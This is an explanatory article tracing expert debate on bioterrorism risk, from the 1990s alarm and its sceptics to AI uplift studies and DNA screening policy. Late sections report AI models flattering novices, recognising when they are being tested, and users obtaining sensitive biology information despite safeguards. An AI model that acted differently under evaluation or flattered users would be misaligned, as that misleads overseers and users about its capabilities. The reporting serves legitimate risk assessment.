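# How expert views of the bioterrorism threat changed from the 1990s to the AI era

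## Why did bioterrorism become a leading security fear between 1995 and 2005?

Bioterrorism is the use or attempted use of a disease-causing organism or a toxin by a non-state group or individual to harm people for a political, religious or personal cause. It is rare. In the best-known case before the mid-1990s, followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh put salmonella on salad bars in Oregon in 1984 to swing a local election. About 750 people fell ill, according to Salon's *The battle over bio-terror* (2000), and nobody died. Since 1995 specialists have argued about the chance of a mass-casualty attack, meaning one intended to kill hundreds of people or more. Alarm was high for a decade and drew a sceptical literature in response. Concern returned after 2022 with AI language models and cheap made-to-order DNA, but specialists have disagreed throughout.

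Governments have a far longer record with biological weapons than terrorists do. The United States ran an offensive programme until President Nixon renounced it in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling them. In *Terrorists and biological weapons*, a history of policy under President Clinton, Wright (2006) distinguishes states from terrorists because a state can spend years and large sums on a weapon, while a clandestine group usually cannot. Wright cites a survey of 269 alleged uses of biological agents worldwide in the twentieth century. In 27 of them, a terrorist organisation had possessed an agent, sought one, threatened to use one or shown interest. In five, it used one or tried to, and the Oregon case was the only one in which anybody was hurt.

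Bioterrorism came to be treated as a national emergency for reasons other than this thin record, and at first those reasons had little to do with terrorists.

### The Soviet and Iraqi programmes

Between 1989 and 1992, Western governments learned that the Soviet Union had been violating the Biological Weapons Convention since ratifying it in 1975, and had built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1995, UN inspectors confirmed that Iraq had run a secret biological weapons programme since 1974 and had stockpiled large quantities of agents before the Gulf War. Leitenberg's 2005 monograph for the US Army War College, *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat*, lists these two discoveries among the main reasons that biological weapons became a major security concern.

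In February 1998, the public heard about the Soviet biological weapons programme from one of its former leaders. Ken Alibek had been a deputy director of Biopreparat, the nominally civilian network that hid much of the work. He defected in 1992 and spent years in secret debriefings before appearing on ABC television. Asked how many people the Soviet weapons could have killed, he said they could easily have killed the population of the Earth several times over.

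Officials proposed two ways a state arsenal could become a terrorist threat. Unemployed Soviet scientists might sell their skills, or Iraq might pass weapons to a proxy. Both worries were reasonable, but there was little evidence for either. Leitenberg found one known case of Soviet researchers moving to a country of concern, in which ten or twelve people, mostly from academic institutes, went to Iran. He found no known transfer of pathogens to any other state. When Senator Sam Nunn asked the CIA's director in 1996 whether any state was giving terrorists access to such materials, the director would not claim that one was.

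### Aum Shinrikyo

On 20 March 1995, members of Aum Shinrikyo, an apocalyptic Japanese cult, released the nerve agent sarin, a chemical weapon, on the Tokyo subway. The attack killed 14 people. Wright gives 12 deaths, and the journalist Peter Bergen, writing for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point in 2026, gives 13. The figures differ because the Japanese authorities recognised a thirteenth death after the original prosecutions, and a woman whom the gas had severely disabled died in 2020. The seven deaths in Salon's report match Wright's toll for an earlier sarin attack by the cult, at Matsumoto in 1994.

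The cult's biological programme was a separate effort, and it made no one ill. Salon, drawing on research by Leitenberg, reported that a well-educated team of ten spent about five years and $20 million on anthrax and botulinum toxin, and tried at least seven times to cause mass death. Some tallies are higher because repeated releases at one place can count as one attempt or several. The $20 million is what the biological work cost, while Wright's $1 billion and Bergen's "hundreds of millions" describe the wealth of the whole cult. Leitenberg concluded that the programme failed because the group never obtained virulent strains and apparently could not work properly with the ones it had.

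Experts drew opposite conclusions from the Aum case. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate in genetics who had been warning about germ warfare since the 1960s, called the attack a threshold because a group had shown that it would kill strangers at random with such weapons. He said others would follow. Sceptics pointed out that the cult had money, laboratories, trained scientists and a government reluctant to interfere with religious bodies, yet could not make anyone sick with biological weapons. Both readings hold up, because Lederberg was describing terrorists' willingness to use such weapons and the sceptics their ability, but officials in Washington mostly paid attention to Lederberg's.

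### "Not if, but when"

Before 1995 most terrorism specialists accepted the view of Brian Jenkins of the RAND Corporation that terrorists want a lot of people watching, not a lot of people dead. Within three months of the Tokyo attack, President Clinton signed a secret order on counterterrorism. Richard Clarke, the White House official who drafted it, added a clause giving the highest priority to the threat of terrorists with nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Some colleagues found the wording odd because terrorists used bombs and guns.

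That July, some 400 officials met to discuss the implications of the Tokyo attack. William Patrick, who had developed weapons for the old US programme, told them the question was "not if terrorists will use biological warfare, but when and where". Senate staff used a version of this line in March 1996, the Minnesota epidemiologist Michael Osterholm repeated it on television in 1998, and a senior official at the Centers for Disease Control told Congress later that year that many experts now believed it.

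Officials also argued that biological weapons were easy to make. In 1997 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, described chemical and biological agents as relatively easy to obtain and within reach of small laboratories. That November, Defense Secretary William Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax would kill half of Washington. He did not mention how difficult it would be to acquire, produce and spread. A 1993 congressional study of state warfare had estimated that an aircraft spreading anthrax under ideal conditions could kill between one and three million people. By 1997 a contributor to a leading medical journal was citing that study as a measure of what terrorists might do.

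Fiction contributed to the fear. Clinton read Richard Preston's thriller *The Cobra Event*, about a scientist who releases an engineered virus in New York, and asked officials whether it could happen. In the spring of 1998, Clarke ran a secret exercise for about forty senior people, including Cabinet members, in which an invented hybrid virus spread through the Southwest. No one there discussed whether a terrorist could make it. Seven experts then briefed the president in April and recommended spending almost $2 billion over five years. The health department's bioterrorism budget rose from $15.9 million in fiscal year 1998 to $173.1 million in 1999, and Congress approved $278 million for 2000.

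Wright explains this partly by which experts were consulted. Lederberg and two like-minded colleagues helped choose the seven experts and were among them, and all but one of the seven, by Wright's account, later benefited from ties to companies with biodefence contracts. This is weak evidence of motive, at least for Lederberg, whose warnings began decades before the contracts. Wright's account is more convincing on the questions officials asked. They asked where the country was vulnerable, to which the answer is always "everywhere", and seldom asked who meant to attack and whether they could. Some also argued that better disease surveillance and new vaccines would be useful even if no attack ever came, which made doubts about the threat seem irrelevant.

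### The dissent of the 1990s

In 1997 the General Accounting Office, the investigative arm of Congress, reported that intelligence agencies still thought terrorists were less likely to use chemical and biological materials than bombs, because the materials were harder to turn into weapons and their effects were unpredictable. More than forty federal agencies were by then involved in counterterrorism, and the office could find no sound threat assessment behind their budgets. In 1999 it pointed out that the government had never prepared such an assessment for chemical and biological attacks.

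Congress had also created an advisory panel under James Gilmore, the governor of Virginia. In its first report, in December 1999, the Gilmore Panel judged a mass-casualty attack with such weapons possible but unlikely in the near term. It faulted planners for preparing for the worst case while neglecting smaller, more likely attacks. Paul Pillar, deputy head of the CIA's counterterrorism centre, made a similar complaint from inside the White House working group. He recalled that every preparedness exercise seemed to involve germs or gas, never a conventional bomb. Jenkins called the prevailing method a "fact-free scaffold of anxieties and arguments".

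Some of the people taking the money did not mind how it was justified. Michael Moodie, whose arms control institute had published a collection of sceptical papers, told Salon that public health was decaying and did not excite Congress, and that if germ warfare brought in funds, "that's not bad". Osterholm was certain that an attack would come, but he thought most of the counterterrorism budget was wasted. Of $10 billion, $88 million had reached state health agencies. By contrast, Sidel, Gould and Cohen (2002) argued in *Bioterrorism Preparedness* that officials had exaggerated the threat to serve military and police agendas, and that the programme was taking resources from essential public health work.

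Meanwhile, talk of bioterrorism prompted anthrax threats. Monterey Institute figures in Reason's *Anthrax Attack* (2001) show 91 such threats in the United States in 1999 and 34 in 2000, all of them hoaxes.

### The anthrax letters

In the spring of 2001 Jonathan Tucker, who ran the Monterey Institute's programme on biological weapons, told a reporter for The American Prospect that a major biological attack was not plausible. The attacks of 11 September that year used no biological agent, but they discredited one of the sceptics' two main arguments, that terrorists hold back from mass killing. Vanity Fair's *Unprepared for the Worst* (2001) quoted Margaret Hamburg of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, who said the attacks had removed any hope that terrorists had "a threshold beyond which they wouldn't go". The sceptics' other main argument, that a biological attack was technically difficult,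 still stood.

Envelopes of anthrax spores then reached news organisations and US senators, and 22 people fell ill, of whom five died. The accompanying notes read "Death to America" and "Allah is great". Bergen writes in his Combating Terrorism Center article that, to the Bush administration, the attacks seemed to show that terrorists were now using weapons of mass destruction on American soil. Vice President Cheney began travelling with a full biohazard suit.

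The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's own biodefence institute, and that he had acted alone. He had years of experience and, according to *Corona and Bioterrorism*, published by Germany's civic education agency (bpb), full access to the world's largest repository of lethal biological agents. Ivins died by suicide in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the case. In 2011 a National Academies committee that reviewed the laboratory science found the genetic evidence consistent with a link between the spores and a flask Ivins was responsible for, but less conclusive than the Justice Department had claimed. It held that the science alone could not establish where the spores came from. The committee did not examine the rest of the FBI's evidence and took no position on his guilt.

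If the FBI was right, the 2001 anthrax letters, the deadliest biological attack in modern American history, are evidence of the threat from insiders much more than of the threat from al-Qaida. But the FBI reached that finding seven years after the attack, so policy from 2001 to 2005 was based on first impressions.

### Al-Qaida's laboratory

US forces found the last piece of evidence near Kandahar at the end of 2001, when they overran al-Qaida's camps. Leitenberg reviewed the declassified papers, most of which were old journal articles, many from the 1950s and 1960s. The important pages were letters from a Pakistani microbiologist with a doctorate. He had been attending European conferences and looking to buy cultures and equipment for the group, but he would not do the laboratory work himself. Yazid Sufaat, a Malaysian with a bachelor's degree from a Californian university, did that work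 instead and spent several months trying to cultivate anthrax. An associate later told interrogators that Sufaat never obtained a strain that causes disease.

Officials described al-Qaida's programme as more advanced than the public evidence shows. In February 2002 CIA director George Tenet said that bin Laden was "pursuing" a sophisticated research programme, and a year later that he had a sophisticated "capability". A presidential commission reported in 2005 that the effort had been extensive and well organised. It also passed on reports that the group had isolated an unnamed "Agent X", though it admitted doubts about their reliability. The commission worked from classified material, so outsiders cannot rule out its account. On the public evidence, al-Qaida was serious about acquiring a biological weapon and had begun recruiting suitable people, but it did not have one.

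In April 1999 bin Laden's deputy, Ayman al-Zawahiri, wrote of biological and chemical weapons that "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention" by repeating how easily anyone could make them. Leitenberg traces the remark to Cohen's display of the bag of sugar.

### Thirty billion dollars

The anthrax letters ended the argument about budgets. According to Leitenberg's monograph, the federal government appropriated almost $30 billion to counter bioterrorism within about four years. In a later review essay, Leitenberg put the total authorised at $57 billion, with annual spending proposed at $10 billion. The 2006 budget allocated $1.76 billion for biodefence research at the National Institutes of Health, compared with $120 million for influenza, and in March 2005 more than 750 microbiologists signed an open letter protesting against the institutes' priorities. The money also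 gave more people access to dangerous material. By 2005, 11,000 people had hands-on access to virulent agents, according to the Australian radio documentary *Biowar* (2005). Tucker, interviewed for the programme, thought insiders were the most likely suspects.

Warnings about bioterrorism grew as biodefence budgets rose. In University Times' *Bioterrorism* (2003), Tara O'Toole, whose centre had helped stage the smallpox exercise Dark Winter in 2001, called bioterrorism the greatest security threat of the century and the 2001 anthrax letters "a mere wake-up call". In January 2005 the Senate majority leader, Bill Frist, told the World Economic Forum at Davos that the greatest existential threat in the world was biological, and predicted an "inevitable" attack within ten years. At Harvard that June, he added that a few technicians "of middling skill" could mount one with a few thousand dollars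 of equipment.

Gerald Epstein, a security analyst, gave Congress a more careful version of Frist's warning in February 2005, without setting a date. He argued that exactly what terrorists could do at the time mattered less than it seemed, because defences take years to build and biotechnology was spreading in the meantime. Sooner or later, he said, people who wanted to use the capability would be able to get it. Frist's ten years ended in January 2015 without a mass-casualty biological attack.

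## Why did Leitenberg, Mueller and others think the threat was exaggerated?

Milton Leitenberg, an arms control scholar at the University of Maryland, opened his 2005 monograph with Frist's prediction of an "inevitable" attack. He asked whether bioterrorism really was the greatest existential threat in the world, and answered, "No. Absolutely not." He had studied biological weapons for nearly forty years and took them seriously. In *Bioweapons* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2005), a review of Leitenberg's previous book, Alan Pearson reports that Leitenberg saw the spread of state programmes as the worst long-term danger. Leitenberg objected to officials crediting terrorists with abilities that no terrorist group had shown.

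### Counting real incidents

In the 1990s researchers compiled five databases of biological and chemical incidents, which together covered almost the whole twentieth century. They included hoaxes, threats, purchases of material and actual attacks. Leitenberg insisted on separating these categories, because some analysts and government advisory groups had counted hoaxes as biological events. Very few incidents remained once the hoaxes were removed. Most of the real attacks involved ordinary industrial chemicals, and many were murders of individuals. The Monterey Institute's compilation showed one death in the United States from biological or chemical terrorism in a hundred years.

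Two collections of case studies, edited by Jonathan Tucker and John Parachini, examined 28 groups and individuals in detail. Several cases that journalists and scholars often cited turned out to be untrue. Leitenberg knew of only one terrorist group, the Oregon cult, that had managed to grow a disease-causing organism.

The databases are better evidence of attacks than of preparations. Al-Qaida's laboratory was missing from the public record until soldiers reached Kandahar, and a group that quietly gave up its efforts might never appear there. But no successful mass-casualty attack occurred, and one would have been hard to miss.

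### The five requirements

Leitenberg blamed part of the exaggeration on vocabulary. Once people called every use of a biological weapon "bioterrorism", they could easily credit a small group with abilities that the Soviet and American programmes had needed years and large staffs to develop. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, had written that a small quantity of anthrax could kill hundreds of thousands of people. Leitenberg replied that even a much larger quantity might kill anywhere from no one to 95,000 people, depending on its quality, the weather and how it was delivered.

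He then listed five things an attacker must do: obtain a suitable strain, handle it correctly, grow it so that it keeps the right characteristics, store it and scale up production properly, and disperse it effectively. Failure at any one is enough to prevent a mass-casualty attack. Leitenberg put no numbers on this, but a group with an even chance at each of five independent steps would complete all five about once in 32 attempts. Aum Shinrikyo failed at the first step despite its wealth. Iraq's government failed in the early 1970s and again between 1974 and 1978 before its programme produced anything.

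In practice the steps are not independent, because someone who has spent a career working with a dangerous organism may be able to do most of them. The list therefore gives much stronger reason to doubt that amateurs could succeed than to doubt that experts could.

Two later books explain why the steps are hard even for people who have the instructions. In *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013), Kathleen Vogel, who studies how scientists work, argued that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, practical skill that is learned by doing and hard to pass on in writing. She re-examined experiments that had alarmed security officials, such as the laboratory synthesis of poliovirus in 2002, and found that they had relied on the experience of particular teams. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley compared state programmes with Aum Shinrikyo's and concluded that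 money and equipment mattered less than whether specialists could work together for long periods and learn from each other. Secrecy makes this harder, especially for terrorists. *Better Threat Assessments Needed on Dual-Use Science*, a policy brief from International Security, similarly faults intelligence assessments for focusing on narrow technical details and neglecting the social conditions of scientific work.

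A group can also acquire tacit knowledge by hiring someone who has it. Al-Zawahiri, one of al-Qaida's leaders, wrote in 1999 that finding a specialist was the "fastest, safest, and cheapest way" to start a programme. Al-Qaida found a microbiologist, but he would not do the laboratory work.

### Dark Winter and Atlantic Storm

Many politicians learned about bioterrorism from exercises in which participants act out their response to an imaginary attack. The designers of Dark Winter, the smallpox exercise of June 2001, assumed that each infected person would infect ten others. Leitenberg put the historical average at three. In the third round of infection, a single original case leads to 1,000 new cases at a rate of ten, but only 27 at a rate of three. At the higher rate, the players could do almost nothing to contain the outbreak. Leitenberg wrote in a later chapter, *Assessing the Threat of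 Bioterrorism*, that Dark Winter had influenced Vice President Cheney and the Bush administration's drive for a national smallpox vaccination programme.

The organisers lowered the initial rate to three for their next smallpox exercise, Atlantic Storm, in January 2005. Leitenberg now objected to their account of how the attackers got the weapon. In the scenario, a splinter group of al-Qaida obtained the virus from a former Soviet facility, hired a former Soviet scientist and worked in a laboratory disguised as a small Austrian brewery. Leitenberg asked the former director of a Western biodefence laboratory how long it would take just to grow the virus. The former director said that competent microbiologists who had never worked with viruses would need five years, and that a less competent group would need at least ten and might never succeed. Ken Alibek, the Soviet defector whose warnings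 had caused much alarm, said he could not understand why people wrote such scenarios.

Tara O'Toole and Randall Larsen, two of the exercise's creators, defended it by citing a secret Pentagon project from the late 1990s. O'Toole said that about four people, only one with any training in biology, had made a harmless substitute for anthrax using materials bought over the internet. Leitenberg disputed almost every part of this. By his account, eight to ten people worked on site, many with postgraduate degrees, and four or five experienced weapons specialists checked their work. The Pentagon wanted to know whether it could detect such a laboratory, so it made sure the team succeeded. If Leitenberg is right about the staffing, the project is poor evidence of what amateurs can do.

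An exercise with an implausible beginning can still be useful practice, because governments have to cope with an epidemic however it started. Two members of Atlantic Storm's European advisory panel suggested basing the exercise on pandemic influenza, which can occur without a terrorist attack, but the organisers rejected the idea.

In 2006, the Department of Homeland Security ranked 28 biological agents in a formal risk assessment. It estimated the likelihood of an attack largely by asking dozens of specialists. Leitenberg thought these estimates were based on little intelligence about actual groups, and he called the result an assessment of vulnerability, which did not establish who might attack.

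### Money and publicity

Leitenberg also argued that the exaggeration was harmful. The US institute for infectious disease research awarded 33 grants for work on six bacteria that the government regarded as possible weapons between 1996 and 2000, and 497 between 2001 and 2004. Grants for other diseases, including tuberculosis and AIDS, fell by 20 to 50 per cent over roughly the same period, while malaria, tuberculosis and HIV/AIDS were killing at least five million people a year.

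Comparing death tolls is a good way to decide where money would save the most lives now, but it is less useful for deciding how much a country should spend on an unlikely event that could be very large. Leitenberg accepted that a biological attack might be a "low probability but high impact" event if the attackers had a high-quality weapon and released it in the best conditions.

Leitenberg also argued that warnings about bioterrorism had attracted terrorists to it. He wrote that some people acknowledged the exaggeration but defended it as the only way to get public money for preparedness. He thought the exaggeration was almost certainly the greatest single cause of terrorists' interest in biological weapons. The main evidence is al-Zawahiri's remark that al-Qaida had noticed these weapons because its enemies kept talking about them. That is striking evidence about one group, but Aum Shinrikyo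 began its biological work in 1990, years before American officials were giving such warnings on television. Publicity can encourage people who want to kill many others and would choose a biological weapon to do it, but such people also exist without it.

### Mueller and the terrorism industry

John Mueller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, approached the subject through the history of foreign threats. His *Simplicity and Spook* (2005) collected Cold War predictions that proved badly wrong. In 1960, for example, the CIA calculated that the Soviet economy might be three times the size of America's by 2000. Failed alarms like this are a good reason to be suspicious of the next one, though they cannot prove it false. Mueller also recognised that Americans had underestimated Japan before Pearl Harbor.

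In *Six Rather Unusual Propositions about Terrorism* (2005), Mueller began his argument that the threat of biological terrorism was exaggerated with the weapons' poor performance. Scientists had understood the basic principles for a century, and governments had spent heavily on the weapons for decades. Conventional and nuclear weapons had become far deadlier in that time, while the problems of controlling and dispersing biological agents remained. His argument is stronger for small groups than for states, because Soviet scientists overcame some problems that the British and Americans had not.

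Mueller treated the attacks of 11 September as an aberration. In the twentieth century, fewer than twenty terrorist attacks had killed more than a hundred people. After a suitcase bomb brought down an airliner over Lockerbie in 1988, no bomb in checked luggage had destroyed an American airline's plane. He admitted that extreme events are sometimes followed by worse ones, as the First World War was followed by the Second.

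He also insisted on judging what enemies could do as well as what they wanted. He pointed out that American communists had wanted to overthrow the government but had never been able to. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (2014) goes further by listing among its "myths" the belief that terrorists want biological weapons for mass-casualty attacks. It is reasonable to call this a myth about most terrorists, but Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaida plainly did want such weapons for that purpose.

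Mueller attributed the persistent fear to a "terrorism industry" of politicians, officials, journalists and security entrepreneurs. Officials lose little by passing on a vague warning if nothing happens, but they may lose their careers if they stay silent before an attack. Bruce Hoffman, a terrorism specialist who had compiled one of the five databases, said that bioterrorism had become a "cash cow". These incentives are a reason to check the evidence for such warnings, but they don't show that the warnings are wrong.

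Mueller argued that overreaction often did more harm than terrorism itself. He wrote that the Postal Service's response to the anthrax letters cost about $5 billion, or $1 billion for each person killed. He also cited a study which found that more than a thousand people died on the roads in late 2001 because they were afraid to fly. He developed the argument in his 2006 book, *Overblown*.

Mueller conceded that biological weapons could in theory kill hundreds of thousands of people, perhaps millions, and that terrorists might solve their technical problems "with advances in technology and knowledge". Gerald Epstein's reply to the sceptics focused on this possibility.

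### Epstein's reply

Epstein told Congress in February 2005 that the spread of biotechnology would "inevitably" bring biological weapons within terrorists' reach. He argued that this mattered more than terrorists' current abilities because defences would take "several years" to build, so his case did not depend on any group being close to a weapon.

Leitenberg replied to predictions of bioterrorism that "'inevitably' is longer than 'several' years." He had a point, because a prediction without a date can never be proved wrong. People had also been giving such warnings for a long time. In 1986 Douglas Feith, then a Pentagon official, had argued that progress in microbiology was making biological weapons more dangerous, but terrorists had achieved very little with them since. Even Joshua Lederberg, who had warned about germ warfare for decades, said in 2001 that he expected to see primitive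 attempts before advanced ones.

Still, Leitenberg's reply was too short. His evidence was about what terrorists could do in 2005, and Epstein could accept all of it. They disagreed about how quickly the five requirements would become easier to meet, and the history of failed attempts is little help in predicting that. In his review, Pearson criticised Leitenberg for saying so little about technology. He agreed that the chance of a serious attack was probably low and would stay low for some time, but added that "it may be greater than he thinks". The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington group that shared Leitenberg's scepticism, acknowledged that scientific progress might gradually bring these weapons closer to terrorists' reach, but argued that this did not justify planning around the worst case.

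### The insider

When Leitenberg wrote his monograph, nobody had publicly identified the sender of the anthrax letters. He called the letters the "sole outlier" among the failures and said their meaning would change entirely if the sender came from the American biodefence programme. O'Toole had quickly concluded that al-Qaida was responsible, and her memorandum arguing this reached the FBI and the director of the CIA.

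The FBI's naming of Bruce Ivins in 2008 helped the sceptics' case. If the FBI was right, terrorist groups still had no comparable success, and the one technically accomplished attack came from a government scientist with decades of experience and a professional laboratory, which fits the tacit-knowledge argument well.

It also strengthened the case of those who feared a lone actor, meaning an individual who plans and carries out an attack without an organisation, because one person had apparently managed what Aum Shinrikyo's team could not. Leitenberg concluded that the biodefence boom had increased the danger by training more potential insiders. By August 2008, 14,797 people at 399 American institutions were authorised to work with the most dangerous agents, compared with perhaps several hundred scientists before 2001.

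### Three attempts at a forecast

The Carnegie Endowment, an influential foreign policy institute, called Leitenberg's monograph a "much-needed antidote" to exaggeration. But the sceptics never persuaded most of Washington, and in 2008 a National Academy of Sciences panel still described a biological attack as "arguably the most important homeland security challenge of our era".

The best evidence of how far specialists disagreed is a survey that Senator Richard Lugar conducted in 2004 and 2005. Booker, Baxter and Scouras re-examined it in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2024). Lugar and his staff approached 132 weapons and national security experts they knew, and 85 took part. Among other questions, Lugar asked for the probability of "a major biological terrorist attack that inflicts numerous fatalities", without saying how many deaths counted as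 numerous.

| Period | Answers | Median | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next five years | 83 | 10% | 19.7% | 0–89% |
| Next ten years | 79 | 20% | 32.6% | 0–100% |

No such attack took place in either period. That reflects badly on anyone who answered 90 per cent, but much less on the typical respondent, since someone who gives a 20 per cent chance of an attack expects none four times out of five. Booker and colleagues also found suspiciously many answers between 50 and 59 per cent. Many of these respondents had probably written 50, which can mean "I don't know".

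Their calculations also show that the absence of an attack proves little. If the true chance of an attack were 5 per cent in every five-year period, the probability of seeing none in twenty years would be 81 per cent. At 15 per cent per period it would be 52 per cent, and at 25 per cent it would be 32 per cent. Twenty years without an attack would be really surprising only if the chance per period were close to a half or higher. At 55 per cent, the probability is 4 per cent. The base rate, meaning how often an event has happened in the past, is therefore good evidence against the most alarmed experts but weak evidence that the risk is tiny. The calculation also assumes that the risk stays constant, which Epstein would not have accepted.

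The most famous forecast came in December 2008 from a commission that Congress had set up on weapons of mass destruction and terrorism. Its nine members, led by former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent, deliberated for six months and interviewed more than 250 people, according to Government Technology. They concluded that, unless the world acted urgently, terrorists were "more likely than not" to use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere by the end of 2013. The WMD Commission (2010) later described this judgement as unanimous and said that the weapon was more likely to be biological. The commission did not publish its members' individual estimates.

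The Cato Institute's *Predicting Alarmism* (2008) complained that the commission's report, at more than a hundred pages, never explained why a terrorist attack with a weapon of mass destruction was "more likely than not" by the end of 2013. The lack of explanation is worse because the commission itself accepted that terrorists' biological capabilities were rudimentary. No such attack had happened by the deadline. In April 2013 a man in Mississippi mailed letters containing ricin, a plant toxin, to President Obama and a senator, but nobody was hurt, and counting the letters as the predicted attack would make the term "mass destruction" meaningless. The commission's members could still say that governments had acted in time to prevent an attack, but nobody can test that claim.

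*Assessing the Bioweapons Threat* (Boddie, Watson and colleagues, 2015), published in *Science*, reported a survey of specialists. Officials deciding how to regulate research that might help someone make a weapon needed to know how likely an attack was, but Boddie and colleagues called such an assessment "fraught with uncertainty". The specialists still disagreed widely about the chance of a large-scale attack within ten years, and none had occurred by 2025.

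## Why did concern return after 2022, and how far did expert estimates move?

For years after Leitenberg and Epstein disagreed about how quickly biological weapons would become easier to make, there was little new evidence. Then two technologies renewed the debate. Companies had learned to make long stretches of DNA cheaply to order, so an attacker might obtain a dangerous organism without stealing it. In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model, which is software trained on enormous amounts of text to answer questions and follow instructions. A chatbot that could guide someone through laboratory work might stand in for the kind of specialist al-Qaida had struggled to recruit. The COVID-19 pandemic had also reminded governments how much harm a virus can do, whatever its origin.

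### DNA by mail order

A laboratory that needs a gene can send the sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and mails it back. This cost roughly ten dollars per letter of the sequence around 2000, and about ten cents or less by the early 2020s.

In 2017, news emerged that virologists at the University of Alberta had assembled horsepox virus from purchased DNA. The DNA cost about $100,000, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, a 2026 review of the evidence. Horsepox is harmless to people, but it is closely related to smallpox, which officially survives in only two high-security laboratories. The work suggested that smallpox might be made the same way, so guarding those laboratories no longer looked like enough to keep others from obtaining it.

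David Evans, who led the Alberta team, specialized in this family of viruses. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that experts can rebuild a virus from mail-order DNA, but only weak evidence that anyone else could. Kathleen Vogel had made much the same point about the 2002 poliovirus synthesis.

The poliovirus work also led companies towards DNA synthesis screening, which checks both the customer and the sequence ordered. Gerald Epstein, who had warned Congress in 2005, and two colleagues describe the history of these checks as a series of reactions by government and industry, starting with software that companies could use or ignore (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*). Voluntary screening left large gaps. In a study released in 2024, Kevin Esvelt's group at MIT placed a test order for pieces of a dangerous virus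 with 38 providers, and 36 filled it. A buyer would still have needed the skill to turn the pieces into a working virus.

American rules have changed twice since then. In April 2024 the Biden White House issued a framework telling federally funded life scientists to buy synthetic nucleic acids only from suppliers that screened. A year later President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a notice from ASPR, the health department's preparedness office. The replacement appeared on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late.

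NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a policy that requires anyone who takes federal life-science money to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. Suppliers must verify their customers, screen orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology has tested, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding at once and stay ineligible for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, and a lone actor is unlikely to hold a federal grant. Bills in both chambers of Congress would extend screening beyond federal grantees, but neither had become law by mid-November.

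Specialists welcomed the policy with reservations, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in Science. Esvelt thought it would make misuse harder, though a buyer could still split an order among several suppliers. Drew Endy of Stanford doubted that the standards institute would get enough money for the work. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the policy leaves out benchtop machines already in use, and that scientists can alter an organism without making its DNA from scratch. Like some officials in the 1990s, she wanted more spending on measures that would help in any epidemic, such as vaccines and hospitals.

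### From web search to virology

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, told the US Senate in July 2023 that within two or three years AI might enable many more people to carry out large biological attacks. The first experiments gave little support to this claim. In January 2024 the RAND Corporation reported on teams that had spent weeks planning an imaginary attack, some with a chatbot and the internet and others with the internet alone. Judges found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. OpenAI ran a trial with 100 biologists and students and found slight gains that could have been due to chance.

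Researchers were looking for uplift, which is how much better a person can complete a task with an AI model than with other sources such as the internet. This early evidence showed almost none, and sceptics concluded that chatbots only repeated what a search engine could find. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI models for biological risk, thought the sceptics undervalued convenience. He told Transformer that there is a stark difference between typing one question and getting everything put together, and "trying and probably failing" to find the pieces yourself.

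In the spring of 2025 SecureBio introduced the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. Its designers wanted questions that draw on laboratory experience and are hard to look up. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 per cent of expert virologists, even on questions within their own specialities.

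This challenged the argument from tacit knowledge. Götting suggested that people call such knowledge "tacit" because they need years of practice to retain so many scattered facts, whereas a model can retain them without it. That may well be true of troubleshooting, but it is less obviously true of manual skills, which no written test can measure.

AI companies tightened their safeguards within months. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of protections against misuse and theft. It did so partly because, in its own trials, novices made notably better plans for acquiring a biological weapon when they had the model. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier trials of this kind were tiny, some with only eight to ten participants. In July OpenAI applied its own higher level of biological safeguards to ChatGPT Agent. Both companies called the step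 a precaution, and neither had established that its model could help a novice through every stage of acquiring a weapon.

OpenAI and Anthropic sounded more worried in the winter of 2025–26. In December, OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm. In February, Anthropic called Claude Opus 4.6 its strongest biology model yet and kept it at AI Safety Level 3. It also said it was unsure how uplift in a test translates into the real world.

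In exercises that Google and Anthropic ran on Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.6, the models generally made experts faster but confused novices by flattering them, leaving out details and showing poor strategic judgement. In another test, no model could reliably design DNA orders that both escaped screening and worked. Transformer adds that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so a reassuring result may not reflect what they would do for a real user.

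### On the screen and at the bench

Two studies from 2026 measured how much AI models available in mid-2025 helped novices. Their results differed widely, apparently because one study set its tasks on a computer and the other in a laboratory.

Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with access to AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. Novices with models beat experts on three of the four tests for which the researchers had experts' scores. The models often did better on their own, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. Almost 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty in obtaining sensitive information despite the safeguards. Just ten people did all the written and multiple-choice tasks, so the size of the effect is less certain than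 it looks, but it is too large to dismiss.

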